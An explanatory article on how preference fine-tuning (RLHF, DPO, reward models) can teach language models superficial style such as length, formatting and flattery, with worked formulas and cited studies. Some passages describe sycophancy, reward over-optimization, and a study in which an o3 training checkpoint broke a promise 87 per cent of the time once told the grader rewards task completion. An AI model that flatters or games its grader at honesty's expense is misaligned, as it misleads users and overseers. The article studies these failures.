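# Overfitting to superficial style in preference fine-tuning of language models

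## How models are fine-tuned on preferences

Preference fine-tuning trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each comparison is a preference pair, which consists of two answers to the same prompt, one labelled chosen (better) and the other rejected. This stage follows pretraining on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and developers use it when nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Chosen answers often share surface traits, such as length, lists, confidence or flattery, and a well-known problem is that a model can learn those traits instead of whatever made the answers better.

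A prompt might ask for the full price of a shirt that costs 80 dollars after a 20 per cent discount. One answer reads "100 dollars, since 80 is 80 per cent of 100". Another runs to 160 words under three headings, adds 20 per cent of 80 to 80, and ends with 96 dollars in bold type. If a rater marks the short answer as chosen, the label fits a preference for correct answers, short answers, or answers without headings equally well. If the rater is in a hurry and marks the long one, the label favours an answer with headings and a wrong sum. What a model can learn about arithmetic from such labels depends on where they come from and how the training algorithm uses them.

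### Where the pairs come from

Preference data originally comes from people. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces an early labelling screen from the AI company Anthropic. A worker chats with a model, and two candidate replies appear at the bottom, with room for notes and a general rating. Some early projects had workers mark their preference on a scale with eight steps, an even number to prevent ties. The training code then discarded the strength of the preference and recorded only which reply won. Ordinary users do similar work when a chatbot shows them two replies and asks which is better. Lambert prints one such pair from ChatGPT, in which the replies were very close, as an example of how noisy this data can be.

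"Chosen" is also a relative term. It means only that an answer was preferred to the other one in its pair, so both may be wrong. The label usually doesn't record how many people agreed with it, either. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, noted that nearly all datasets of the time either used one rater per pair or published only the aggregated verdict, which doesn't distinguish a narrow majority from a unanimous vote.

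Human labels are expensive. Lambert's example of a smaller contract comes to about $500,000. Many teams instead use an LLM judge, a language model that picks the better of two answers. A widely used prompt, reprinted in Lambert's *Lecture 2*, instructs the judge to be impartial, write an explanation and finish with a code for A, B or a tie. Other dataset builders have answers graded one at a time and then pair the top-graded answer with a random lower-graded one, as UltraFeedback did in 2023. Lambert says in *Lecture 6* that most modern training with DPO, a method explained below, relies on labels from a strong model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such labels as scalable but warns that they may inherit the judge's biases.

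Some preference pairs can be built without a judge reading the answers. In mathematics, a script can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. A cruder rule always prefers the larger model's answer. The developers of the open model Olmo 3 used this rule to make 125,000 pairs, with the chosen answers from Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones from the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B, as *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes. The rule picks the larger model's answer even when it is wrong and the smaller model's is right. It relies on the delta learning hypothesis, which holds that the stronger model is better overall and that training can learn from this difference despite such errors. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) specifies that incidental differences between the two models must not outweigh differences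 in correctness.

### From labels to scores

To turn labels into something a computer can optimise, most methods assume that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the gap between two scores fixes the chance of one answer beating the other. This is the Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If r(A) is 1.5 and r(B) is 0.4, the gap is 1.1 and the sigmoid of 1.1 is 0.75, so A should win three comparisons out of four. Scores of 11.5 and 10.4 would give the same result, so a single score means little by itself. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) ran one reward model over the public dataset HH-RLHF, and even the chosen answers averaged −4.2, while the rejected ones averaged −8.4. Lambert treats the formula as an approximation that worked in early systems and remained in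 use.

A reward model estimates these scores from pairs. Engineers usually take a language model and attach a last layer that outputs a single number at the end of an answer. For each pair they compute both numbers and minimise

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

With the scores above, the loss is 0.29 if A is the chosen answer and 1.39 if B is. Each training step raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected answer's, with the strongest push on pairs that the model currently ranks incorrectly. Lambert notes that engineers typically make only one pass through the pairs, to avoid overfitting to them. The loss depends only on the two scores, not on the rater's reasons, so the model can lower it by using any property of the text that helps predict the label.

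### Putting the scores to use

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling. The language model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the program returns the one with the highest score. The language model does not change. If the developer then fine-tunes it on the winners, the method is called rejection sampling, for which Lambert suggests 10 to 30 answers per prompt or more. Because best-of-N returns only the top-scoring answer, a single scoring error can determine the output. If eight samples for the shirt prompt include seven plain correct answers and one tidy wrong answer that the reward model overrates enough to rank first, best-of-8 returns the wrong answer.

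Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. In this setting the model in training goes by the name of the policy, meaning a distribution over answers to a prompt. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more probable. When the scores come from a reward model of this kind, the whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and people use the name even when an LLM judge supplied the labels. The standard objective includes a brake:

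maximise E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy and π_ref a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers, and it grows as the policy shifts towards answers that the frozen copy would rarely produce. β sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, the policy could start producing kinds of text for which the reward model is no longer accurate, or produce only a few high-scoring answers.

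The objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. The best policy multiplies each old probability by an exponential of the reward, and a smaller β makes it favour higher-reward responses more strongly. If A and B start out equally likely and the score gap is still 1.1, a β of 1 gives a policy that favours A by 3 to 1, the same odds as among the raters. With β at 0.1, the policy favours A by about 60,000 to 1, even though one rater in four would disagree.

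### Direct preference optimization

Fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it is laborious. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on the pairs directly, and their method, DPO, opened preference training to many smaller groups. They took the exact solution above and solved it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

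So a policy's own probabilities imply a reward. Z(x) is too expensive to compute, since it sums over every possible answer, but it depends only on the prompt and cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from that of another. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss, with c for the chosen answer and r for the rejected one:

loss = −log sigmoid(β log(π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)) − β log(π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)))

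Each step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the implied reward ranks the rejected answer higher. Because only the gap between the two matters, both answers can become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that ranking pairs correctly therefore does not establish that the policy writes better answers.

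A simplified policy shows what this loss takes from a pair. Describe every answer by a fixed list of numbers φ(x, y), say whether it is correct (1 or 0), its length in hundreds of words and its number of headings. Let the policy's probability for an answer be proportional to exp(θ · φ(x, y)), where θ holds one weight per feature, and let the frozen copy have the same form with weights θ_ref. The log-ratio in the loss is then (θ − θ_ref) · φ(x, y) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which again cancels. What remains is

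loss = −log sigmoid(β (θ − θ_ref) · Δφ), where Δφ = φ(chosen) − φ(rejected)

This is logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum, applied to the difference between the two answers' features. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, prove the same reduction for a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features. Under this simplification, RLHF and DPO fit the same kind of equation to the same pairs.

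In the shirt example, the features are correctness, length and headings, with values (1, 0.1, 0) for the plain answer and (0, 1.6, 3) for the long one. If the rater chooses the plain answer, Δφ is (1, −1.5, −3). At the start of training θ equals θ_ref, and the first step changes the weights in proportion to Δφ, so this one label raises the weight on correctness and lowers the weights on both length and headings. If the rater chooses the long answer, every sign flips and the step lowers the weight on correctness. The sizes of these changes depend on the units, but the signs do not.

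Training needs other pairs to separate correctness from length. When a long correct answer beats a short wrong one, the weight on correctness rises again, but the earlier change to the weight on length is reversed. Where such pairs are scarce, the model can keep its weight on a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data without making an answer better. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with this equation, noting that the loss falls whether the feature that predicts the winner is spurious or actually improves the answer.

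In real datasets the two sides of a pair do differ on the surface. Chang and colleagues measured three public ones:

| Dataset | Mean length of chosen answers (tokens) | Mean length of rejected answers (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 1,055 | 624 |
| HelpSteer3 | 439 | 373 |
| HH-RLHF | 79 | 73 |

These averages show a length signal that a model can learn, and it is much stronger in the first dataset than in the third. A fuller answer is often a better one, so this doesn't mean that anyone rewarded length for its own sake.

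A real language model has no fixed list of features; it forms its own during training. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming such a list. They assume that the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt come independently from two distributions. Under the policy that minimises the DPO loss, each answer's probability is then its old probability times a factor. This factor is the ratio of the answer's frequency among chosen answers to its frequency among rejected ones, raised to the power 1/β. This result holds even if the Bradley-Terry model is false.

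These results all describe a perfectly optimised policy, but actual training can stop far short of that. Chen and colleagues examined four tuned models on one dataset of human preferences and found that, after a correction for length, each gave the chosen answer the higher probability in only 53 or 54 per cent of pairs. With a typical β, perfect optimisation would have put three of the four at 97 per cent or more. The models date from 2023 and 2024, but the gap is a reason to treat the formulas as describing the direction in which training changes a model, and to measure separately how close it comes to the optimum.

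### Preference training in 2026

For a prompt like the one about the shirt, a developer today would probably use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards instead of collecting preferences. This method replaces the reward model with a program that checks the final answer against a key or, for code, runs the tests. An answer of 100 passes and 96 fails, whether or not the response has headings. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says that preference tuning shapes taste well but correctness poorly, and that work on reasoning and agents often skips it.

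Reward models trained on preferences are still used where no program can check the answer. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) divides reinforcement learning into a part with verifiable rewards and a part without, and trains a reward model on preference pairs for the second. DPO also remains in use, mostly in open and smaller models. *Limite 1B* (2026), for example, reports a single pass of a variant that averages over an answer's length. Lambert thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one, and that most large laboratories have the engineers to do something stronger.

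*Rufus-Air* documents a full current pipeline, in which supervised fine-tuning is followed by six stages of reinforcement learning, on reasoning, coding, instruction following and three kinds of agent work, and then by RLHF. Chang and colleagues put RLHF last because a learned reward is easier to exploit than a test suite, and a late stage gives the policy less time to exploit it. They also reported that answers had grown longer over the earlier stages without becoming correspondingly more useful, so they subtracted a length penalty from the reward. They left out prompts with complex constraints because the reward model could not judge them reliably. The RLHF stage raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of open-ended prompts, from 83 to 89 per cent on hard prompts and from 39 to 53 per cent on creative writing, with an LLM, Claude Sonnet 4, as the judge.

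## Superficial style and genuine task quality

A spurious feature predicts the preference label without making an answer better. This definition does not specify what "better" means or whether anyone can tell from the data. Two papers from 2026 give exact definitions, which do not always agree.

### Two definitions of a spurious feature

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, split the features of an answer into causal ones, which capture how useful the answer really is, and spurious ones. They assume that changing the spurious features while holding the causal ones fixed would not change human preferences. Under this interventional definition, headings are spurious if adding three of them to the plain answer about the shirt, without changing the sum, changes nobody's verdict. The correct weight on headings would then be exactly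 zero.

Taken literally, the assumption conflicts with an example in the same paper. Moya and colleagues write that one source of spurious features is annotators who prefer longer or more formal answers when the content is equal, but changing the length does change those annotators' preferences. The paper addresses this in a remark, explaining that a feature is spurious because it should not determine what the policy does, even if it sways annotators. "Human preferences" therefore has to mean something like the judgments people would make after reading carefully, which no dataset contains.

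Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, start instead from a true reward R, meaning the quality that the developer actually wants, and a fixed list of features. Their definition is statistical. A feature φᵢ is spurious if

E[R | prompt, all listed features] = E[R | prompt, all listed features except φᵢ]

The condition means that φᵢ adds no information about the expected reward once the prompt and the other features are known. Any feature that fails it is "structurally relevant". The averages are taken over an audit distribution, which is whatever prompts and answers the developer uses for measurement.

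Whether a feature counts as relevant or spurious therefore depends on which other features are listed. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and 80 per cent of the long answers in a collection are correct, compared with 50 per cent of the short ones. If length is the only listed feature, it is relevant, because long answers have a higher expected reward. If correctness is also listed, length becomes spurious for the same answers, because correctness determines the reward at any length.

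Lamparth and colleagues also require that the features can vary separately. For almost every answer in the collection, there must be another possible answer that differs on φᵢ and matches it on every other feature. Without this condition, a feature that the others fully determine would automatically count as spurious. They concede that the condition is fragile for text, because a very short answer has no room for many exclamation marks, bullet points or headings.

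Altering a feature and averaging over it can give opposite results. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) introduced the idea that a text classifier's prediction should not change when an irrelevant feature is altered, such as an actor's name in a film review being classified by sentiment. In *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023), Fawkes and Evans proved that this invariance implies certain statistical independences, but that these independences do not limit how often an intervention would change the outcome.

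One of their constructions can be adapted to raters and lists. If half the raters approve only of answers with a list and the other half only of answers without one, average approval is 50 per cent either way, so the presence of a list does not predict it. Yet adding or removing a list would reverse every rater's verdict. Lists are therefore spurious under the statistical definition if R is average approval, but not under the interventional definition applied to each rater.

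Lamparth and colleagues treat the causal notion as more basic and their own definition as the part of it that we can detect from data. The two coincide if the answers are varied enough, no hidden cause affects both the features and the reward, and effects do not cancel out exactly (as they do in the list example).

### What the labels leave open

Preference labels alone are not enough to apply either definition. As the shirt example showed, one label can fit several reasons equally well, and adding more pairs in which the same features occur together would not distinguish between them.

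Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, used causal inference to work out when preference data is enough to learn what people prefer. One condition, positivity, requires every combination of the relevant features to occur in the data. Complete answers usually take some elaboration, so few are also succinct, and a model has few examples from which to learn the effect of each property separately. Another condition is that the people who judge one kind of answer must not differ systematically from those who judge another. This fails when users write their own prompts. Medical experts, for example, ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and may also like jargon more than other people do. A model trained on their choices could wrongly generalize that preference to everyone.

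An experiment in the same paper shows the harm that missing combinations do. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar took answers from UltraFeedback with existing scores for truthfulness and instruction following, and defined the true reward as one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score. They trained reward models on sets of pairs that differed in how strongly the two scores were correlated, then tested each model on new pairs with the same correlation as its training set and on pairs with a negative correlation.

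| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation (%) | Accuracy, negative correlation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3 | 64.5 |
| 0.3 | 68.3 | 62.0 |
| 0.6 | 67.8 | 59.7 |
| 0.9 | 67.6 | 57.8 |

In UltraFeedback as a whole the correlation is 0.63, so the third row is close to the real dataset. Both features are quality features, so the result applies beyond style. A reward model has trouble separating any two properties that usually occur together. The experiment gives less evidence about how often a reward model favors a superficial property over a quality one.

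A second experiment simulated two groups of raters, one judging helpfulness and the other harmlessness. When each group saw only its own type of prompt, all three reward models got just under 55 per cent of pairs right on the combinations of rater group and prompt type that were missing from training. Guessing would get 50 per cent right.

Preference labels alone cannot settle whether a feature is superficial style or part of genuine quality. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend making controlled changes to the answers, and note that data from several different sources may also help, since the conditions they give are sufficient but not necessary. In practice, a person often just decides. Lamparth and colleagues observe that anyone who sets out to remove a bias is declaring the feature spurious.

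### The Deep Value Benchmark

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) measures which explanation language models prefer when examples fit two equally well. Its prompts describe a user who repeatedly chooses between two AI assistants. The user always picks the assistant that combines a particular value with a particular surface attribute, such as avoiding harm with formal language, over one that combines a competing value with the opposite attribute, such as justice with informal language. A test question then swaps the attributes, and the model must predict whether the user would pick avoiding harm in informal language or justice in formal language.

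The values came from two established lists, one of moral duties and one of basic human values. The 20 pairs of surface attributes included formal versus informal address and adapting to the user versus behaving consistently, so "style" here covers more than writing. Crowdworkers had rated the attributes as shallow and widely applicable, with neither side of a pair clearly better. Ashkinaze and colleagues built 400 combinations of values, attributes and settings, showed the models 5, 20 or 40 examples of each, and asked ten test questions each time.

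Across nine models from the Gemini 2.0, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 families, predictions followed the deeper value 30 per cent of the time on average, and every model scored below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. More examples made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Explicitly instructing the models to follow the deeper value raised the average to 33 per cent. Reasoning step by step lowered it to 25 per cent, and the models' written reasons often mentioned the surface attributes.

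A user who always picked the formal assistant may have cared about formality, and nothing in the examples rules that out, so the 30 per cent is not an error rate. The models' result after explicit instruction is harder to excuse, because the instructions specified what to go by. The models did well when Ashkinaze and colleagues told them which values the options embodied, so they seem to have difficulty inferring a value from choices. People predicted the value-based choice 91 per cent of the time in a validation study, but their task was easier because the researchers told them what the user valued.

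The benchmark tests how models learn from examples in a prompt, without fine-tuning. Ashkinaze and colleagues interpret the result as a sign of tendencies from earlier training, and they leave open whether fine-tuning could teach a model to generalise the value. The benchmark is therefore evidence that these models, which date from 2024 and 2025, leaned towards surface attributes when examples were ambiguous, but it is only indirect evidence about what DPO or a reward model learns from preference pairs.

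### Hard cases

Many maths prompts tell the model to put its final answer in a box so that a script can find it. For these prompts, removing only the box turns a pass into a fail, so the box is relevant under both definitions. When a prompt doesn't ask for a box, the box is just decoration. But the statistical definition classifies each feature once for the whole collection, so the box counts as relevant for every prompt even if only some require it. A developer has to audit the other prompts separately to find out whether the box matters there.

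*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* offers a rule of thumb for markers such as boxed answers. If the task requires a marker, it should appear in both chosen and rejected answers, so it cannot help predict the label. By this reasoning, a marker that does separate the two sides must reflect which generator wrote the answer. This holds only if both generators follow the instruction. If the smaller model often omits the box, a preference for boxed answers is partly a preference for following the prompt, which is a matter of quality.

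Length is harder to isolate, because cutting a long answer usually removes information, and lengthening a short one without adding information means padding it. An experiment that holds content fixed therefore tests only whether people like padding. The limitations section of *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether human preferences are independent of length, since people tend to rate a thorough explanation above a vague one and some users ask for long answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) adds a practical reason to prefer longer answers, which is that skipping unneeded text on a screen is easier than asking a follow-up question.

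Lamparth and colleagues accept that length contributes to quality by making answers more comprehensive, but also correlates with hedging and flattery. Their definition generally treats length as a relevant feature, so their framework does not count it as a new bias when a correction aimed at something else makes answers longer. They acknowledge that this understates the problem.

The right length also varies with the task. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, the reward peaks at a higher level of conciseness for summaries than for creative writing. A single weight on length, as in the simplified policy of the previous section, cannot represent this difference. A preference for length that is reasonable within one range also does not justify answers of any length. In the *HelpSteer3-Preference* experiments, reinforcement learning against a reward model trained on English pairs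 produced answers substantially longer than any in the reward model's training data.

A developer would want to remove unwarranted confidence rather than make training indifferent to confident tone. Suppose a confident tone adds 0.2 to the value of a correct answer, because the reader can act on it, and subtracts 0.2 from the value of a wrong one, because it misleads the reader. If half the answers are correct and tone is unrelated to correctness, these effects cancel on average, so an analysis that doesn't account for correctness would classify tone as spurious. Accounting for correctness would show that tone affects the value of both correct and wrong answers, in opposite directions. A general penalty on confident wording would also make correct answers less useful.

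Agreement with the user cannot always be varied separately from correctness while the prompt stays fixed. Suppose a user writes that a shirt cost 96 dollars before the discount, when the correct answer is 100. A correct response to this prompt has to disagree with the user, so the condition that features must vary separately fails. One solution is to keep the answer and change the opinion in the prompt, since the same response would agree with a user who had written 100. On questions with a checkable answer, agreement should add no reward beyond the reward for correctness. But when a user wants encouragement before an exam, some warmth may be part of a good reply.

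### Style that readers want

Lists are the clearest example of a stylistic feature that many readers like. If people find a list easier to use, changing only the formatting changes their considered preference, so lists are not spurious under the interventional definition. Lambert defends the stylistic side of preference training in his textbook. He responds to critics who dismissed early RLHF as "just style transfer" by arguing that style and information are intertwined. A retelling of familiar material can become a bestseller, and he thinks a model is valuable even if it is only more fun to use.

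*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) used GPT-4o to propose reasons for 18,319 human choices from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the replies of two models. Most choices were given two reasons. Clarity came up in 48 per cent of cases, thoroughness in 39, accuracy in 29 and conciseness in 15, but the mix depended on the topic. Humour rarely came up in questions about computing but was among the distinctive reasons in the arts and humanities, so a developer who treated humour as spurious everywhere would be wrong about some of these users.

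These reasons are a model's guesses about why people voted as they did. Vodrahalli and colleagues checked them with 50 human raters, who picked the proposed reason from a list of six options more than 70 per cent of the time, but those raters were also explaining somebody else's choice. The percentages show what could plausibly account for the votes, but not that clarity caused nearly half of them, or that voters who liked a clear answer had checked whether it was true.

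Ashkinaze and colleagues draw on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between what people want in the moment and what they want to want, on reflection. A preference for readable lists may well survive reflection. But few people who chose a tidy answer over a plain, correct one would stand by that choice after learning that the tidy answer's arithmetic was wrong.

Under both definitions, whether a feature is spurious depends on whether it deserves any weight at all. For features like lists, it seems better to ask how much weight they deserve. If readers like lists a little, the right weight is small and positive, and the failure is learning one so large that a list makes up for a mistake. This can happen even if every rater sincerely likes lists. It is enough that lists also appear more often in answers that won for other reasons, and that the preference pairs rarely separate lists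 from those reasons.

### Neighbouring failures

Ordinary overfitting happens when a model fits accidents of its particular sample, such as a rater's misclick. The model then does worse on new pairs from the same source, and more data fixes the problem. A length shortcut still works on new pairs from the same source, because long answers win there too. In the experiment on UltraFeedback, raising the training correlation from 0 to 0.9 reduced performance by less than two percentage points on pairs with the same correlation and by almost seven on pairs with a negative one. A developer who checked only the usual held-out data would have noticed little wrong. Moya and colleagues accordingly split the error after deployment into a part that shrinks as the dataset grows and a part, caused by spurious features, that does not. The term "overfitting to style" loosely refers to the second part.

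Over-optimization of a fixed reward model requires a policy that searches for high scores, but a reward model can have a length shortcut before anyone uses it. Light optimization against that model may do little harm. Stronger optimization can lead the policy to answers that the reward model misjudges for any number of reasons, and the KL penalty is meant to limit this risk. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, observed this problem in agents that learned rewards from preferences. Optimizing a reward based on the wrong features gave high predicted rewards and low true ones. Irrelevant input features, noisy preferences and an incomplete view of the situation made the problem worse. A shortcut is thus one of several causes of over-optimization. DPO can also learn a shortcut directly from the preference pairs,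 without a separate reward model to over-optimize.

Learning a shortcut is only one way a model can become sycophantic. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) lists sycophancy among the biases of preference models, along with length and vagueness, and suggests that annotators may have preferred sycophantic answers more often. If they did, a model that flatters has correctly learned the preference in the labels, and better inference from the same labels would not remove the flattery.

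A model might also use a style because it expects a grader to reward it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking, and defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The paper excludes an agent that learned to score points in a boat-racing game by circling and hitting targets instead of finishing, because the agent had no notion of a grader. A policy that writes long answers only because long answers won in training falls outside the definition for the same reason.

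The difference between superficial style and genuine task quality shows when a model's beliefs about the grader change. Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a model on invented documents that made opposite claims about what the grader rewards, then compared the copies' behavior. Some claims concerned only style, such as using double quotation marks in code. In checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, the model's coding style followed the preferences the documents attributed to the grader more closely as training went on.

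The effect extended beyond style. In a task that tempted the model to break a promise, a late checkpoint broke it 87 per cent of the time after reading that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9 per cent after reading that it rewards honesty. An earlier checkpoint broke it 40 and 24 per cent of the time, respectively. Such documents should not affect a length shortcut, because it does not depend on any belief about graders. However, the distinction between a shortcut and behaviour aimed at a grader is not sharp. Højmark and colleagues note that situational awareness comes in degrees, and a model could learn to give long answers out of habit and later keep doing so because it expects a grader to reward them.

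## Why training on preferences rewards style

A policy can learn to favor long answers without modeling who grades them. Moya and colleagues showed that certain averages over the preference pairs are enough to cause this in the simplified policy described earlier, whose probability for an answer is proportional to exp(θ · φ). They worked out how DPO changes the weights on causal and spurious features (quality and style, for short). Their main theorem is that style almost always ends up with some weight, though the exceptions are important.

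### The first step

Write d for θ − θ_ref, the change that training makes to the weights. With Δφ as before, the chosen answer's features minus the rejected one's, the DPO loss averaged over all pairs has the gradient

∇L = −β E[(1 − sigmoid(β d · Δφ)) Δφ]

The factor in front of Δφ is the probability the model currently gives to the wrong order. Before training, d is zero for every pair, so the factor is one half. The gradient is then −(β/2) μ, where μ = E[Δφ] is the average difference between chosen and rejected answers.

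The first training step changes each weight in proportion to how much higher chosen answers score on that feature, on average, than rejected ones. In the Arena Human Preference data, chosen answers are 431 tokens longer on average, so a policy of this form would start by putting weight on length. This first step would be the same whether the raters liked length or the better answers happened to be long. Later steps can, in principle, separate these two cases.

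### Where training settles

To find the resting point, Moya and colleagues assume that the margins β d · Δφ stay well below 1 and replace sigmoid(z) with the straight line 1/2 + z/4. The gradient becomes

∇L ≈ −(β/2) μ + (β²/4) Σ d, where Σ = E[Δφ Δφᵀ]

Σ is the second-moment matrix. Its diagonal holds the average squared difference on each feature, and its other entries hold the average product of the differences on two features. The first term of the gradient is a constant push, and the second is a resistance that grows with the weights. They balance when

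Σ d = (2/β) μ

With one quality feature and one style feature, solving for the weight on style gives

d_s = (2/β) × (V_q μ_s − C μ_q) / (V_q V_s − C²)

Here μ_q and μ_s are the average amounts by which chosen answers exceed rejected ones in quality and style, V_q and V_s are the average squared differences, and C is the average product of the two differences. The denominator is positive unless the quality and style differences are always proportional.

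The numerator shows the two ways style gets a weight. Moya and colleagues call the first mean bias, where chosen answers have more of the style on average (μ_s is not zero). The second is leakage, where style is correlated with quality (C is not zero) and weight meant for quality ends up on style.

Equal average lengths don't make a dataset neutral about length, because the leakage term has a minus sign. Suppose longer answers tend to be better, and a developer selects pairs so that chosen and rejected answers have the same average length. Then μ_s is zero and C is positive, so the weight on length is negative. If better answers are usually longer but the chosen answers are no longer on average than the rejected ones, the pairs must favor shorter answers at a given quality.

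β doesn't help to separate the two features either. It scales all the weights in d by the same factor and leaves the ratio of style to quality unchanged.

### Labels that follow quality alone

According to the theorem, if either μ_s or C is nonzero, the weight on style is "generically" nonzero, meaning that values picked at random would practically never make it zero. The exception is V_q μ_s = C μ_q, which holds when chosen answers lead on style by exactly as much as their lead in quality would predict.

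The numerator is zero when labels depend only on quality. Suppose the two answers in each pair are in random order, with a difference q in quality and s in style, and the first answer wins with probability sigmoid(wq) for some small w. Its wins minus its losses then average wq/2. Multiplying this by q and by s and averaging over all pairs gives μ_q = wV_q/2 and μ_s = wC/2, which cancel in the numerator. Style therefore gets no weight, however strongly it correlates with quality, and quality gets weight w if β is 1.

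The linear approximation doesn't cause this. DPO for this policy is logistic regression, which recovers the true rule from unlimited data if the rule has the right form and all its inputs are available. If the true rule ignores style, the learned weight on style is then zero.

Moya and colleagues assume that changing the style alone would not change anyone's preference, so their setting is close to the exception. A reply to a sceptical reader in the comments on a companion post, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (2026), makes the stronger claim that, under the post's assumptions, ordinary preference training puts weight on how good an answer looks even if the labels match true quality perfectly and the data are infinite. That claim needs at least one more condition, such as that the model detects quality imperfectly or that training stops early.

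Early stopping matters because the first training step increases the weight on every feature that chosen answers have more of. Moya and colleagues ran gradient descent on a simulated dataset of 10,000 pairs with five quality features, five correlated style features and labels that depended only on quality. The weight on style rose above the value the formula predicts, then drifted down, but was still too high after 15,000 steps. They attribute the gap to margins that had grown too large for the approximation to hold, but unfinished training could be another reason.

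If quality and style each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5, small gradient steps on the approximate loss first raise the style weight to 0.19w, when the quality weight is 0.62w. Further steps bring the style weight back towards zero. The slow part of this correction runs at a rate proportional to one minus the correlation, so it is 50 times slower at a correlation of 0.99 than at 0.5. Developers often make only one pass through the preference pairs, so training may end long before the correction is complete.

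When raters reward style, preference training teaches the policy to favor it too. If their labels depend on quality with weight w and on style with weight u, the policy learns the same weights.

### When quality is hard to see

Style can also gain a lasting weight from perfectly clean labels if the model receives only a noisy measure of quality. The following example applies the formula to invented features. Quality and style differences each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.5, β is 1, and the labels follow true quality with a small weight w. The model receives quality plus independent noise instead of true quality.

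The noise raises V_q from 1 to 1 + v, where v is its variance, and leaves every other quantity as it was. The learned weights are then

quality: 0.75w / (0.75 + v), style: 0.5vw / (0.75 + v)

With no noise, the weights on quality and style are w and 0. With a noise variance of 1, they are 0.43w and 0.29w. With a noise variance of 3, they are 0.2w and 0.4w, so the policy weights style twice as heavily as quality, even though style played no part in the labels.

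A style that correlates with quality is evidence of quality. When the direct measure of quality is imprecise, the best available predictor of the label uses both that measure and the style. More careful raters would not change this, because the raters in the example already judge only on quality.

The amount of noise needed for style to overtake quality depends on the correlation between the two. At a correlation of 0.5, the noise variance must exceed 1.5, which is more than the variance of quality itself. At 0.99, a noise variance of 0.02 is enough.

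Preference training should therefore teach more style on tasks whose quality is hard to detect. A policy can probably detect whether the answer about the shirt ends in 100 or 96, but it has much more trouble detecting whether the fourth step of a long proof is valid, or whether a literature review describes its sources fairly. If tidy formatting correlates equally with good work in all three tasks, the same kind of labels would teach mostly correctness in the first and a good deal of formatting in the others. By this reasoning, a more capable model, which detects quality more accurately, should depend less on style, as long as the labels track quality.

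On hard tasks, raters often have the same difficulty judging quality as the model does. Suppose the raters observe quality with a noise variance of 1 and rely on style as much as the formula prescribes. Their labels then give quality a weight of 0.43w and style a weight of 0.29w, and even a model that measures quality perfectly will learn those weights. If the model has its own independent noise of variance 1, its weight on quality falls to 0.18w and its weight on style rises to 0.41w. Style then has more than twice the weight of quality, which neither source of noise would cause alone.

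Both routes seem to occur in real data. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that matching the user's beliefs is one of the best predictors of human preference, which suggests that raters reward agreement directly. They also cite work in which two methods of removing length from the reward lowered overall accuracy on human preferences and more than doubled the failures on prompts where raters favoured the longer answer, so length carried some information about what the raters wanted. We can't tell from these findings how much each route contributed to a given model's bias toward longer answers. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* argues that style differences are more likely to predict the label when the answers come from only a few pairs of models.

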